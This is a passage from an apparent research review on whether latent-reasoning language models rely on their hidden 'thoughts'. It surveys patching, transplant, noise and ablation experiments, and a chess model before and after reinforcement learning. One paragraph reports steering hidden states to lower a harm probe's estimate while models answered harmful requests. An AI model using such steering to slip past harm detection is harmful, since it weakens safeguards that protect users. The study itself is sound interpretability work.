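Commuter's three donor-implied answers are about what chance would produce. It gave 25 wrong answers, and if these were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, about three would match the donor by accident. Accidental matches are a bigger problem when there are fewer possible answers. In a two-choice task, a model that the transplant had broken would give the donor-implied answer about half the time. A researcher can measure the rate of accidental matches by counting how often noise alone produces the donor-implied answer.

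Accuracy after the transplant also separates Driver from Commuter here, with 24 correct answers against 175, but it doesn't show why Driver's accuracy fell. If the transplant had merely broken the model, Driver's 176 wrong answers would be spread evenly over the other nine digits, and only about 20 would match the donor's. In fact 158 match, which shows that the content of the thought changed the answer.

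### Necessary and sufficient information

Heimersheim and Nanda test separately whether information is necessary, meaning the model fails without it, and whether it is sufficient, meaning restoring it is enough to bring back the answer. They test necessity by putting a corrupted state into a clean run and checking whether the model fails. For sufficiency, they put a clean state into a corrupted run and check whether the answer returns.

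Backups make corruption and restoration tests give different results. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting just one leaves the answer intact, so neither looks necessary. If both are corrupted, restoring either one brings the answer back, so each is sufficient. Driver's thought is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a study that only corrupted it would miss its role. If the model needs both components together, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

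The transplant experiment by Aswal and colleagues was a test of sufficiency. The original question gave the clean run, its partner question the corrupted run, and the transplant the patched run. Their recovery score measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

recovery = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)

For clean probabilities P and another set Q,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

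where the sum runs over every possible next token x. Recovery is negative if the patch makes the output less like the clean run. Aswal and colleagues averaged each divergence over the words of the answer, leaving out fixed openings such as "The answer is". For each position they reported the layer with the highest score, which makes the information look as influential as it is anywhere in the network.

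Suppose only two answers are possible, and the right one has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.6 in the patched run. Then KL(clean, corrupted) is 1.758 and KL(clean, patched) is 0.226, so recovery is 1 − 0.226/1.758, or about 0.87. But patching restored only 62.5% of the probability the right answer had lost. If the right answer's probability in the patched run had been exactly 0.5, recovery would still have been 0.79. In this example, a model could score 0.75 and still give the wrong answer the higher probability, so it helps to report the answers alongside the score.

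When the corrupted prompt is an ordinary question, as it was for Aswal and colleagues, the restoration test is an interchange intervention scored differently. The clean question is the donor and the partner question is the recipient. Recovery measures how far the output moves towards the donor's, even if the final answer stays the same, whereas the donor-following rate counts only cases where the answer switches to the donor's.

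Restoring an activation can repair a model's answer even if the information it carries came from elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer. Restoring the neuron's output alone repairs it, because that output already reflects the earlier steps. A high recovery score at a late layer may therefore mean only that the model has computed the answer by that layer.

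### Checks on the result

A single strength of intervention can mislead, so it helps to vary the dose, as Aswal and colleagues did in their magnification experiment. If the columns of B are the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive, then BBᵀh is the part of the thought h that lies along them, and the intervention is

h ← h + (α − 1)BBᵀh

Setting α to 0 deletes that part, setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged, and larger values magnify it, up to 100 times in this experiment. If the information matters in normal use, effects should appear at values of α close to 1. Effects that appear only at 50 or 100 show that the vector can influence the answer, but not that it normally does.

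The researchers repeated every dose with the same number of random directions. On arithmetic, deleting the chosen directions lowered accuracy in every model, while deleting random ones had no effect. But magnifying either set changed answers about equally often, so the effect at high doses was weak evidence about the chosen directions. The two interventions may also differ in size, even with the same number of directions. A random set of k directions in D dimensions contains, on average, k/D of a vector's squared length, and the chosen set may contain much more. A stricter control would move the thought by the same distance in both cases.

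If a researcher suspects a backup, disabling it along with the thought can show whether the thought normally matters, but she also needs to test the backup on its own. Suppose she blocks the answer position in the invented models from reading the first two numbers in the prompt. Driver still gets 176 right, because its thought contains their sum. If she also adds noise to the thought, Driver's score falls to about 20. Commuter's score falls to about 20 as soon as she blocks the numbers, with or without noise. Both models fail when she disables both routes, so that result alone can't distinguish them. She can identify Driver because it still works when either route is disabled alone.

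A positive control checks that a method can find content known to be there. Without one, a failure to find content means little. Before examining the chess model's thoughts, Kshirsagar tested the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a hidden state makes the model likely to produce. On written chess reasoning, at one layer, the lens identified the next piece the model would mention about 94% of the time. An older tool managed roughly 0%, so its failure to find content at that layer would not have been evidence that the content was absent.

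The swap experiment by Zhang and colleagues contains a similar control. Giving models written reasoning from another question sharply reduced accuracy, so swapped reasoning can affect answers in their setup. But in both cases, the control used words and the main test used latent vectors. A method might work on words and miss information that a latent thought encodes differently. A stronger control would use a latent model known to depend on its thoughts. The training method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* could help build one, because it trains a network to respond correctly to transplants. In the four-input example, it raised the score from 81.25% to 100%.

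Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the latent thoughts in Llama 3 8B, 17.9% of the answers changed but accuracy hardly moved, so changes from right to wrong must have nearly balanced those from wrong to right. Swapping written reasoning changed 52.8% of answers. Latent thoughts therefore had less influence than written reasoning, but more than the nearly constant accuracy suggested. Neither percentage shows whether the new answers were the ones the swapped-in content implied.

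The way unreadable outputs are counted can change the results of these comparisons. Kshirsagar measured how often the chess model, after reinforcement learning, played the same move with zeroed thoughts as with normal ones, and found 87.5% agreement when unreadable outputs were at first excluded. Counting them as disagreements lowered the figure to 14%.

### When the model rejects the donor

A low donor-following rate doesn't prove that a model ignores its intermediate information, because a transplanted thought often contradicts the prompt, and the model may read both and follow the prompt.

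Suppose the prompt adds 4 to the right answer's logit lead and the thought adds 2, for a total lead of 6. Replacing the thought with a donor's thought that adds 2 to a different answer cuts the lead to 4 − 2 = 2, so the model doesn't switch. If this happened on every problem, the donor-following rate would be zero even though the thought normally supplies a third of the lead. Measuring the logits would show the lead dropping from 6 to 2, which is one reason to record them as well as the answers.

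Written reasoning gives a more obvious case. If a researcher inserts a wrong sum and the model corrects it in the next sentence, the model has evidently read the sum. But its final answer doesn't follow the inserted content, so the donor-following rate counts the trial as a failure.

A low rate can also mean that the researcher transplanted too little. On arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues recovered only a little of the original output by restoring one thought at a time, but much more by restoring all the thoughts together. The neighbouring thoughts left in place may override the effect of a single transplanted one.

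It can help to use donors that conflict less with the prompt, or to block the model's access to the part of the prompt that contradicts them. If the donor-following rate then rises, the model was able to use the thought all along, and the conflict had hidden this. If the rate stays low, there is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the thought, provided that the same transplant works in a model known to rely on its thoughts. However, blocking part of the prompt is itself unusual, and a model may then start to use a thought that it ignores when it can read the whole question.

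## Do models use their latent thoughts before any reinforcement learning?

Models trained by imitation alone do use their latent thoughts on arithmetic, most clearly when the model is small. They mostly don't need them on the ProsQA logic puzzles, and on general-knowledge questions the thoughts have only a slight influence. Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about latent reasoning, partly because they tested different tasks and training methods. (The chess model described earlier also went through reinforcement learning, so it isn't part of this comparison.)

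### Swapped thoughts on knowledge questions

Zhang and colleagues make the most negative claim, calling latent thoughts "uninterpretable placeholders". They ran the swap experiment described earlier on four models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question.

| Model | Accuracy with latent thoughts, own → swapped | Latent answers changed | Accuracy with written reasoning, own → swapped | Written answers changed |
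|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% |

A model that took its answer entirely from another, randomly chosen question would be right about 25% of the time and would change its answer about 75% of the time. When their written reasoning is swapped, Llama 2 and Falcon come within two percentage points of both figures. Guessing would produce the same numbers, so the models may not have followed the swapped text, but they got almost no help from the real question.

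Latent thoughts had much less influence, but swapping them still changed some answers in every model. Accuracy changed little, so the changed answers were probably on questions where the model gave no answer a much higher probability than the others.

Zhang and colleagues had also taught the models latent reasoning on a different task, fine-tuning them on ProntoQA, a simpler relative of ProsQA, before testing them on MMLU. Latent thoughts that help a model follow made-up rules may contain nothing useful for questions about law or chemistry. The swaps therefore show that latent thoughts matter little on an unfamiliar task, but not whether the same models use them on logic puzzles. The training could transfer badly, as it did for Llama 2, which scored 39.7% with latent thoughts and 75.2% with written reasoning.

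In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models that were answering harmful requests. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions, then shifted hidden states just far enough to lower the probe's estimate of harm. In Llama 3, shifting the written reasoning changed the output as intended in 50% of cases, but shifting the latent thoughts did so in only 5%. In Qwen, the rates were close, at 11.87% for written reasoning and 9.62% for latent thoughts. The comparison may favour written reasoning, because each model had only five latent thoughts, while written reasoning usually has many more tokens to shift.

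### Noise on arithmetic

Thoughts matter much more on arithmetic. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and replaced each of its six thoughts with a mixture:

new thought = r × noise + (1 − r) × thought

Pass@5 is the share of problems for which at least one of five sampled answers is right. It fell from 39.20% with no noise to 38.67% at r = 0.2, 34.80% at r = 0.4, 20.32% at r = 0.6, and 12.59% at r = 1, where nothing of the thought remained. If the experiment had stopped at r = 0.2, the thoughts would have seemed hardly to matter.

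Wang, Vu and colleagues stress the 12.59% that survived, and question how much the thoughts contribute. But Pass@5 makes the remainder look large because it gives the model five attempts. The average number of right answers among the five fell from 1.55 to 0.32, so accuracy per answer fell by about four-fifths, from 31% to 6.4%.

Two other groups got similar results with different kinds of damage. Cui and colleagues reduced a GPT-2 Coconut model's accuracy from 34.09% to 3.79% by adding very large noise. Aswal and colleagues trained a GPT-2 Coconut model that lost about four-fifths of its accuracy when they removed its thoughts. The transplants by Aswal and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the content of the thoughts matters too.

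### Does stronger supervision make models depend on their thoughts?

Cui and colleagues suspected that models ignore latent thoughts when training doesn't specify what the thoughts should contain. They compared two weakly supervised methods, Coconut and CODI, with two strongly supervised ones, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. Coconut's training scores only the words that follow the thoughts. CODI also trains the model's final hidden state to match that of a teacher model that reasons in words. SIM-CoT adds to CODI the requirement that a decoder be able to recover each written step from the matching thought. CoLaR trains latent states to match averages of the written tokens' representations.

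The table gives their noise results on GSM8K. The retention ratio is the score with noise divided by the score without it.

| Method | Supervision | GPT-2, no noise → noise | Retention ratio | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise → noise | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 34.09% → 3.79% | 0.11 | 36.97% → 20.61% | 0.56 |
| CODI | Weak | 43.59% → 8.87% | 0.20 | 55.57% → 27.45% | 0.49 |
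| SIM-CoT | Strong | 42.23% → 7.05% | 0.17 | 56.03% → 10.08% | 0.18 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 18.44% → 2.84% | 0.15 | 25.23% → 3.32% | 0.13 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. The Llama results support this, but the GPT-2 results don't. All four GPT-2 models lost about 80% or more of their accuracy, and Coconut, which had weak supervision, retained the least. This may be because GPT-2 can't do much multi-step arithmetic without intermediate steps, so it has to use its thoughts however it was trained. Llama may be able to solve more problems directly, in which case supervision would affect whether it does.

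On ProsQA, too, strong supervision didn't guarantee that a model depended on its latent thoughts. The Llama SIM-CoT model scored 100.00% without noise and 97.60% with it. Only CoLaR lost much accuracy on these puzzles, and with no latent steps it fell to about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

CoLaR's dependence came with the lowest arithmetic scores of the four methods. Cui and colleagues also suggest that strong supervision leaves less room for a thought to represent several possible solutions. When they sampled 100 answers per problem from the GPT-2 models, CoLaR gave 3.21 distinct answers on average, and the other methods gave about 13 to 16. But SIM-CoT was among those other methods, and in Llama CoLaR gave slightly more distinct answers than CODI or SIM-CoT, so the evidence for a general trade-off is weak.

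### What is lost when the thoughts are removed?

Removing latent thoughts takes away both their content and the positions they occupied. Two of the models described earlier help separate these effects. The filler control goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but uses the same filler tokens for every question instead of latent thoughts. The altered-curriculum model has latent thoughts, but 30% of its training examples are drawn from a different stage. Aswal and colleagues also repeated their GPT-2 tests with Llama-3.2-1B.

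On ProsQA, removing the thoughts made almost no difference in GPT-2 or Llama, except in the altered-curriculum GPT-2 model, whose score fell from 96.0% to 91.8%. Every Llama model scored at least 99.6% with or without the thoughts. The arithmetic results varied much more.

| Model | GPT-2 on arithmetic, with thoughts → without | Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic, with thoughts → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
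| Altered curriculum | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Filler control | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |

Removing the filler tokens from the Llama version of the filler control cut accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%. This loss can't come from a missing latent thought, because the model never had one. The model can use attention to gather facts from the question at the filler positions, and removing them prevents this. So the drop in Coconut's accuracy shows that it needs something at the latent-thought positions, but not that it needs the hidden states it feeds back to itself.

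The altered-curriculum GPT-2 model, by contrast, did better without its latent thoughts. This may be because it started writing out its reasoning instead. Its mixed training kept showing it examples with written steps, and its 39.1% without thoughts is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 model trained to reason in words. When Cui and colleagues mixed earlier stages into Coconut's training, their model also wrote the remaining steps as text when given fewer latent steps. If that happened here, the improvement shows that written reasoning worked better than latent reasoning, but the latent thoughts may still have been useful.

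### What does restoring the thoughts bring back?

Aswal and colleagues tested the content more directly in the restoration experiment, where they inserted hidden states from one question into a run on another. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts together had the largest effect in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut, CODI and the altered-curriculum model. In the filler control, it had the largest effect only in the later layers. In CODI, inserting the hidden states from the prompt also restored much of the output, so the answer doesn't depend on the thoughts alone.

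On ProsQA, inserting the thoughts restored nothing in any of the GPT-2 models, not even the altered-curriculum model, whose accuracy had fallen by about four points without them. In Llama, inserting the hidden states at the filler control's positions had a weak effect. Aswal and colleagues also found a small effect when they inserted only what the attention heads had added at the thought positions, so the thoughts weren't completely inactive.

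The Llama models differed on arithmetic. CODI's thoughts still had a strong effect when inserted into another question, but Coconut's had almost none, even though removing them had cut accuracy by nearly two-thirds. The Llama Coconut model may need the positions the thoughts occupy without depending much on their content, or the rest of the input may have outweighed the inserted thoughts. Aswal and colleagues note that Hao and colleagues also saw weaker benefits from Coconut in Llama than in GPT-2.

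### Use as a matter of degree

To investigate why thoughts have so little effect on ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues calculated a gradient for each thought, which gives the direction in which a small change to the thought would raise the model's error on the right answer fastest. They combined the gradients from many problems and kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of their total squared size. In GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, Coconut needed about 12 directions on ProsQA and 127 on arithmetic.

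Magnifying these sensitive directions on ProsQA changed more answers than magnifying the same number of random ones, as described earlier. The comparison would be misleading if the sensitive directions simply contained more of the thought, but for Coconut the opposite was true. The part of a ProsQA thought in the sensitive directions was only 2.6% as long as the whole thought. For 12 random directions, the expected figure is about

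√(12/768) = 0.125, or 12.5%

Magnifying the sensitive part therefore moved the thought a shorter distance, but it still changed more answers.

These figures also suggest why the thoughts have little effect in normal use. The ProsQA answer responds to certain directions, but so little of an ordinary thought lies along them that magnifying this sensitive part 50 times would make it only 1.3 times as long as the original thought. On arithmetic, the sensitive part was 36.9% as long as the whole thought, which helps explain why deleting it lowered accuracy there. Aswal and colleagues conclude that use is graded, meaning that a thought's effect can be large, small, or too weak to change the answer unless a researcher amplifies it.

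They also tested whether influential thoughts change more from step to step. In GPT-2, each Coconut thought on ProsQA was nearly a copy of the one before, while the arithmetic thoughts kept changing. But in Llama, Coconut's arithmetic thoughts barely changed either, even though the model did badly without them. A model can therefore need its thoughts even when they barely change.

### Are early thoughts decisive?

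Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a more positive account in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They studied models of up to 8 billion parameters, and argue that latent thoughts are compressed reasoning steps and that early ones are "causal hubs". A simple linear map could turn the thoughts into something close to the hidden states at the ends of written steps. This shows that the thoughts contain information about the steps, but not that the model uses it.

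Their best evidence of influence comes from small edits to an early thought. Rotating it towards a vector associated with the answer, without changing its length, changed 21.5% of answers. Moving it one small step in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. These results are better evidence than magnification that thoughts can influence answers in normal use, because the edited thoughts kept an ordinary length. However, the researchers supplied the direction, so the edits don't show what the model itself had put in the thought. These two kinds of edit also improved accuracy on GSM8K, by at most 1.8 points.

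The evidence that early thoughts matter most is weaker. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Fewer answers changed as Chang and colleagues kept more of the initial thoughts, but this would happen whichever thoughts mattered, because they were also removing fewer. A fairer test would compare removing early thoughts with removing the same number of later ones.

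Transplanting all the latent thoughts from another problem (the donor) into a model changed only 2.5% of its answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues emphasise how often a transplant moved the output in the donor's direction, which happened with 48.3% of latent transplants and 30.0% of written ones. They take this as evidence that latent thoughts transfer a reasoning plan. But random shifts would also produce a figure near 50% if every shift went either towards the donor's answer or away from it. The shifts were small too, lowering the probability of the target answer by only about 5% on average.

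### Storage and computation in CODI

Some of the best positive evidence comes from CODI on arithmetic. *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) describes a cycle in which even-numbered thoughts store numbers and odd-numbered thoughts operate on them. Its evidence includes attention patterns, probes and interventions.

Informal experiments posted on the forum LessWrong found similar patterns. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1* used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to a hidden state to see which words the model would predict from it. Intermediate answers appeared most often in thoughts 2 and 4. In *neverix's shortform*, the user neverix also found an alternating attention pattern, but cautioned that the written reasoning CODI learns from produces meaningful attention patterns too.

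A different arithmetic task gives stronger evidence that CODI uses what its thoughts contain. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tested CODI on problems in which each result feeds into the next calculation. On problems with two or three steps, the researchers could decode every intermediate result from the thoughts, while the last input took a separate route to the answer. At some positions, the transplants described earlier also made the model give the donor's answer most of the time.

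Aswal and colleagues then checked whether the storage-and-computation pattern was specific to CODI. Using the logit lens, they found correct intermediate results more often overall in the filler control than in CODI. A similar alternation, varying in strength and timing, appeared in Coconut, in the altered-curriculum model, and even in a model trained only on written reasoning, with thought positions inserted. In every model, thoughts matched their corresponding written steps less closely in later steps.

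The Llama version of CODI did not show this alternation. Removing its thoughts still cut its accuracy from 44.6% to 23.5%, and restoring them brought back much of the original output. CODI therefore seems to use its thoughts on arithmetic, but it can do so without the cycle that *Scratchpad Thinking* describes.

### Task, supervision and model size

The difference between tasks is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. Cui et al. and Aswal et al. each used the same methods and base models on both tasks, and both found that models depended on their latent thoughts much more for arithmetic than for ProsQA. ProsQA states all its rules in the prompt and offers two possible answers. Cui et al. also note that its puzzles repeat the same simple patterns, which makes shortcuts easier to learn. An arithmetic problem requires intermediate results that the prompt doesn't contain.

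Supervision could explain some of the rest, especially in Llama, where SIM-CoT depended on its thoughts much more than CODI did. The two methods are fairly comparable because SIM-CoT is built on CODI here. CoLaR differs from the other methods in more ways, so its strong dependence is harder to attribute to supervision alone.

The effect of model size is less certain. Coconut's retention ratio on arithmetic rose from 0.11 in GPT-2 to 0.56 in Llama when Cui and colleagues added noise, and from 0.22 to 0.36 when Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts. This would make sense if larger models can do more of the calculation directly. But CODI's ratio after removal fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.53. Cui and colleagues also updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained Llama with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. That choice could explain some of the difference in their noise results.

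Zhang and colleagues tested four models that were several times larger again, and swapping the models' latent thoughts had little effect on accuracy. These models had also learned latent reasoning on logic puzzles but were tested on knowledge questions, so either their size or the unfamiliar task could explain the result.

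## What changed when the same tests were run before and after reinforcement learning?

Kshirsagar's chess study appears to be the only published work that runs the same interventions on a latent reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning (RL). It is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, who trained each version of the model once, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Kshirsagar concludes that RL made the model more robust to damaged thoughts but did not make it rely on their content. However, most of the robustness concerns whether the model can still write a readable move, and the thoughts differ so little between boards that it is hard to test whether the model uses their content.

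### Training the chess model

Kshirsagar started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and used LoRA at every stage of training. The model first learned by imitation from 12,002 chess positions. Each position came with a move chosen by the chess engine Stockfish and an explanation in five fixed sections: king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvement.

Latent training then replaced these sections in order, with two latent thoughts for each. The model played a legal move on 46 of 100 test boards with one section replaced, 48 with two, and 19 with three. Kshirsagar had decided in advance to stop if the number fell below 20, and so used the version with two sections replaced for RL. In that version, four latent thoughts replace the sections on king safety and checks, but the model still writes out the other three sections before it moves. If the latent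 thoughts fail, it can get information from those three sections and from the board in the prompt.

RL consisted of 150 steps of GRPO, with four sampled answers per position. The reward was

R = −1 for an illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate

R = 1 for a correct claim of checkmate

R = e^(−c/120) for any other legal move

where c is how much worse the move is than Stockfish's best, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses half a pawn scores 0.66, and one that loses two pawns scores 0.19. Every legal move scores above 0, so going from an illegal move to a legal one always gains more than a point, while two legal moves always differ by less than a point.

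After reinforcement learning, the model made more legal moves, but the quality of its play did not improve. Legal moves rose from 48 to 61 out of 100, while the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice on 10 boards before training and 9 after. On the 42 boards where both versions played a legal move, the median difference in move quality was zero.

### Fewer false checkmates

Before RL, the model wrongly declared checkmate on 19 of the 100 boards. After RL it never did, and this alone may explain almost all of the gain in legal moves. On the other 81 boards, the earlier model played 48 legal moves, or 59%. At that rate, it would have played about 59 legal moves on all 100 boards. The model after RL played 61, or 58 when Kshirsagar ran the same weights again.

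The boards that prompted false claims may have been harder than average. If so, RL also helped the model find moves on them. But a second model, trained with RL while reasoning entirely in words, shows the same pattern. Its false claims fell from 28 to none, and its legal moves rose from 38 to 52. Excluding the false claims, its legal-move rate before RL was 38 out of 72, or 53%.

The false checkmate claims were also worded alike. Comparing explanations for different boards, Kshirsagar found an average similarity of 0.68 among false checkmates, against 0.27 among explanations of ordinary moves. RL may therefore have only had to suppress one stock response. None of the 100 test boards was a real checkmate, so the test can't show whether the model learned to recognise checkmate or just stopped mentioning it. Either way, the improvement could have happened without any change in how the model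 uses its latent thoughts.

### Six conditions, two checkpoints

Kshirsagar tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one from just before RL and one from after it, on the same 100 boards. Each checkpoint was run undisturbed and with each of five interventions.

| What fills the thought positions | Legal moves before RL | Legal moves after RL | False checkmates before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
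| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 19 |
| Average vector | 48 | 58 | 20 |
| Matched noise | 48 | 60 | 17 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 22 |
| Padding (removed, length restored) | 39 | 53 | 18 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 0 |

After RL, the model made no false claims of checkmate in any condition.

The average vector and the noise both destroy any information about the board in the thoughts, but neither reduced the number of legal moves at either checkpoint. The model therefore did not need that information to make legal moves, even before RL. Kshirsagar infers that imitation training had already produced thoughts the model doesn't use, and that RL changed the surrounding network, mostly in its MLP layers.

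The claim about robustness comes from the lower rows, where the retention ratio rose after RL for removal (from 0.92 to 0.98), padding (from 0.81 to 0.91) and zeros (from 0.02 to 0.16). Only the increase for zeros was too large to be explained by the choice of boards. Kshirsagar estimated it at 0.134 (95% confidence interval 0.050 to 0.231). In raw numbers, however, zeros made the model lose slightly more legal moves after RL (49) than before (47).

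Kshirsagar also compared individual moves. With noise in place of its thoughts, the model chose the same move as usual on 82% of boards before RL and 91% after. These figures must include illegal moves, because only 58 of the undisturbed moves after RL were legal. RL may have made the choice of move more stable, but some of the moves that changed under noise would probably have changed anyway. The same weights gave 61 legal moves in one undisturbed run and 58 in another, which Kshirsagar attributes to small numerical differences in how the software ran. Repeating the undisturbed run at each checkpoint would show how many moves change without noise.

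### A lost ability or a broken format?

A later test on 1,000 boards shows how zeros affected the model. Kshirsagar reran all six conditions on only the post-RL checkpoint and counted the outputs that contained a readable move. The last column below gives legal moves as a share of readable outputs.

| What fills the thought positions | Readable outputs | Legal moves | Legal share of readable outputs |
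|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 100.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Average vector | 100.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Matched noise | 100.0% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 100.0% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Padding (removed, length restored) | 83.3% | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Zeros | 19.0% | 11.3% | 59.5% |

With zeros, four out of five outputs contained no readable move. When the model did produce one, it was legal about as often as usual. The same was true of padding. These two interventions did the most harm, seemingly mainly by stopping the model from writing an answer in the required format. An off-distribution input might do this even to a model that makes no use of the thoughts' content.

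The readable outputs may have come from easier boards, though, which would make the last figure look too good. In Kshirsagar's paired results, the model played 113 legal moves with zeros, and on 111 of those boards it also played a legal move undisturbed. So on the 190 boards where zeros left a readable output, the undisturbed model must have played at least 111 legal moves, or 58%. If it played many more than that, zeros also made the moves themselves worse.

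The rise from 1 legal move to 9 under zeros may therefore reflect an increase in readable outputs. There are no figures for readable outputs before RL, but if about 59% of readable moves were legal then too, readable outputs rose from about 2 to about 15. On this estimate, RL made the model better at keeping to its answer format when given an input that never appeared in training. This is a kind of robustness, but it does not have to involve chess reasoning.

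In the larger test, removing the thoughts also reduced legal moves by 2.0 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). Replacing them with the average vector reduced legal moves by 0.2 points, and replacing them with noise reduced them by 1.2, but both of these drops could easily be chance. The model seems to benefit slightly from having something at the thought positions. Kshirsagar didn't repeat the larger test on the earlier checkpoint, so it's unclear whether RL changed this benefit.

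The 900 extra boards seem to come from the same pool of positions as the boards used for RL, so the model may have trained on some of them. Its score without perturbation was no higher on the larger set, so any advantage from this was probably small.

### Thoughts that hardly vary between boards

Kshirsagar measured how similar the thoughts were from board to board by taking the cosine of the angle between the thoughts from every pair of test boards, at each of the four positions. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The average cosine was 0.992 both before and after RL.

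Latent training seems to have produced this uniformity. The same measurement gave 0.874 in the original Qwen model and 0.812 after imitation training in words. Those figures are hard to interpret, because neither model had learned to take its own hidden states as inputs. The four thoughts for a single board are much less alike, with cosines from 0.31 to 0.64. The model appears to produce nearly the same sequence of four vectors for every board.

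This makes some replacement tests less informative than they seem. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7°, so swapping in the thought from another board would barely move the vector, and even a model that used its thoughts might show no effect. In GPT-2, Heimersheim could rotate hidden states by about 40° in random directions before the output changed much. Kshirsagar mentions swapping in another board's thought as though it had been tested, but it was not one of the six conditions.

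A high cosine also doesn't show that the thoughts contain no information about the board. Take the vectors

a = (10, 1, 0) and b = (10, 0, 1)

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.990, because the large first entry is the same in both and accounts for nearly all of their length. Subtracting their average, (10, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. A later layer that used only the second and third entries could distinguish them perfectly. Very large, nearly constant values like those in LLaMA2-7B would push every cosine towards 1 in the same way.

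If the chess thoughts are all about the same length, a cosine of 0.992 leaves 0.8% of the squared length for differences between boards. The part that varies would then be about 9% as long as the whole thought (√0.008 ≈ 0.09), which is enough room for useful information. A researcher could check whether it contains any by subtracting the average thought at each position and training a probe to recover facts about the board from what is left.

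The noise test doesn't have the same weakness, because it replaced the whole thought, including any small part that varied between boards. The model still played as many legal moves, so it doesn't need that part to play legally. It might still use that part when it is there and fall back on the board or the written sections when it isn't. This seems unlikely because the thoughts varied so little, but none of the six conditions rules it out.

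#### What the Jacobian lens found

Kshirsagar checked the Jacobian lens on written chess reasoning, then used it to look for readable content in the thoughts. It returned mostly incoherent words, and they were much the same for every board.

The lens worked earlier on written reasoning, so this result can't be explained simply by the lens never working. However, Kshirsagar could test it only on the names of five pieces, because the model splits "rook" and the names of squares into several tokens. The lens also detects only words that a hidden state makes more likely, so it could miss a latent thought that encodes the board in a form that later layers can use but that doesn't favour any word. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the latent thoughts don't favour the names of pieces than that they contain no information about the board.

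### Could the reward have trained the thoughts?

Perhaps the thoughts stayed uninformative because the main RL run could not directly improve them. Kshirsagar tested this with a second run in which the training signal could reach the thoughts.

In this run the model chose a token at each thought position and took that token's embedding as its next input, instead of its own hidden state. It chose from the 20 tokens with the highest logits, using

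chosen token = the v with the largest value of ℓ_v/τ + g_v

where ℓ_v is the logit of token v, g_v is random noise from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and τ controls how much the noise matters. Suppose one token leads another by 8 logits. With τ = 1 the second token would beat the first about 0.03% of the time, so the model would almost always make the same choice. With τ = 4, the setting Kshirsagar used, the second would win about 12% of the time. The choice itself is all-or-nothing, which gives training no gradient to follow, so the update treats it as a smooth mixture of tokens.

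This run produced a worse model than the main run did. Legal moves rose from 44 to 50 in 150 steps, compared with 48 to 61 in the main run. False checkmates fell from 26 to 15. Excluding them, the share of legal moves was 59% at both the start and the end, so the drop in false checkmates again explains the rise in legal moves.

The thoughts may still have had something useful to learn. The run changed both the kind of input at the thought positions and the path of the training signal. The model had learned to take hidden states there, and switching to token embeddings reduced its legal moves by four before RL began. Treating the choice of token as a smooth mixture also gives biased gradients, as Kshirsagar acknowledges. A fairer comparison would use token embeddings in both runs and block the training signal from reaching the thoughts in only one.

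### Similar results, opposite conclusion

As in the chess study, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* that zeros did far more damage than noise or removal. But they concluded that their model does use its latent steps. They trained Switch, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B that determines when to reason latently about mathematics. It writes a marker to open a latent block, takes at least four latent steps, writes another marker to close the block, and continues in words.

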